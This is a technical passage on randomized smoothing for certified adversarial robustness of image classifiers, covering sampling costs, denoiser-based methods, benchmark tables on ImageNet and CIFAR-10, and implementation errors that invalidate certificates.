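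The chance of certifying too large a radius is thus at most 0.1% for each image. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the bound on p is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ.

A single noisy copy gives no such guarantee, because the theorem applies to the most probable label and one copy's label is a random draw. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 is well inside the certified radius, but a single copy can still get a wrong label 39% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the image until this happens, as with randomised purifiers. At that error rate, a wrong label would win a majority of 100 copies about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 copies less than once in a billion attempts.

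A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 copies, but 110 seconds to certify one. To keep the error rate below 0.1%, it abstained when the vote was too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the classifier abstain, even within the certified radius, by finding a perturbation that leaves the vote almost tied.

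Certification can take less computation when the user only needs to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) updates the bounds after each batch and stops once the answer is clear. On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 531 noisy copies of each image for a radius of 0.5 and about 2,100 for a radius of 2.

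### Certified accuracy and denoising

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from the small chance of a certification error, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound.

Some researchers instead report the average certified radius, which can mislead. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that training methods have raised this average while making classifiers less robust on hard images. This can happen because, under the formula with σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.38 to its radius, as much as raising p from 0.50 to 0.78 on a hard one.

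The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier recognises very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 128 brightness levels, and ordinary classifiers usually fail. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier instead. The proof still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

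Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. They chose the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ and applied the model once to estimate the clean image directly. Running all the usual denoising steps gave lower accuracy because it added realistic details that were not in the original. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoided this and was more accurate than the single step, but it needed 35 passes through the model for each noisy copy.

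Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adapted the classifier to the denoiser's errors. During training, they changed the added noise with a PGD-like sign step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting image.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii:

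| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Special denoiser, 2020 | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Best result without a denoiser before the diffusion method | 57% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser and adapted classifier, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The diffusion denoiser helped most at small radii. At a radius of 3.0, which requires strong noise, it did worse than the best earlier methods. Carlini and colleagues suspect that here too the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image.

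The 2025 figures are the highest in the table but come from only 100 test images, so a result of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. On the same benchmark, Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 68% at a radius of 0.5 for a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. Chance could account for much of the 6-point difference. Even so, diffusion-based methods still appear to lead on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method outperforms every other method in its comparison except those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones.

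Smoothing lowers clean accuracy, and stronger noise lowers it further. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was 88.6% accurate without noise, 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the same noise levels.

Another way to certify a classifier is to build the network so that its margin cannot change faster than a known rate K per unit of ℓ2 distance. An image with margin m then has a certified radius of at least m/K. Certification needs only one pass through the network and has no chance of error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters. It reached 41.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, well below the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues reported four years earlier.

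### A noise level for each image

Weak noise gives high certified accuracy at small radii and none at large ones, while strong noise gives moderate accuracy over a wider range. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let a separate network choose the noise level σ for each image. The theorem assumes that σ stays the same when the attacker perturbs the image, so they also smooth this network and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up. They also formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

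With 10,000 copies, certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing. The method beat the previous way of adapting the noise at most radii, but it compared less well with a fixed noise level. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. A fixed σ of 0.5 gave 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, even without the fine-tuning that the new method received. At a radius of 2.0, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified nothing, while the adaptive method reached 17.0% and a fixed σ of 1.0 reached 24.0%.

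### Changes that break the proof

Small departures from the procedure can invalidate the certificate. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that discard some noisy copies before the vote, such as those on which the classifier is unsure. If a system discards nine copies in ten and a label wins 90% of the rest, that label has won only 9% of all copies. Applying the usual formula to the 90% can give a radius that extends past the decision boundary. In one of their examples, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19 when the boundary is 0.10 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid again.

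Rounding can also make a certificate wrong, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a case with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at distance 0.8. Its corrected procedure is almost as fast as the standard one and gives very similar radii on the image classifiers tested.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids classifying noisy copies. It approximates the network as linear around the image, derives a distribution for the network's predictions and draws the votes from that distribution. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices, and the reported certified accuracy was higher. However, the confidence bound applies to votes from the approximation, while the theorem requires votes from the network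 itself. Noise with a length of 28 is also far outside the range where a linear approximation is normally accurate. Without a bound on the approximation error, these radii are estimates rather than guarantees.

### Per-pixel budgets

Certified accuracy is low at radii large enough to cover the usual ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' adaptive method certifies 8.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just large enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. The true gap may be smaller, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy while AutoAttack gives an upper bound, and because the ℓ2 certificate also covers many perturbations that the per-pixel limit forbids.

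The gap is harder to close for larger images. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 4/255 in each has a length of 6.1. Certifying that radius with p = 0.99 would require σ = 2.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Other noise distributions do little better. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise distribution that certifies an ℓ∞ budget ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation at least on the order of ε√d on nearly all of the d pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise finds that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as d grows.

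Higher resolution has a compensating benefit, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels some of the noise. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. If doubling the width and height only repeats each pixel, the image tolerates about twice as much noise. This offsets the doubling in length of a perturbation whose size at each pixel stays the same. The results on noise distributions also apply only to guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so a method that uses the structure of a particular network could certify larger per-pixel budgets.
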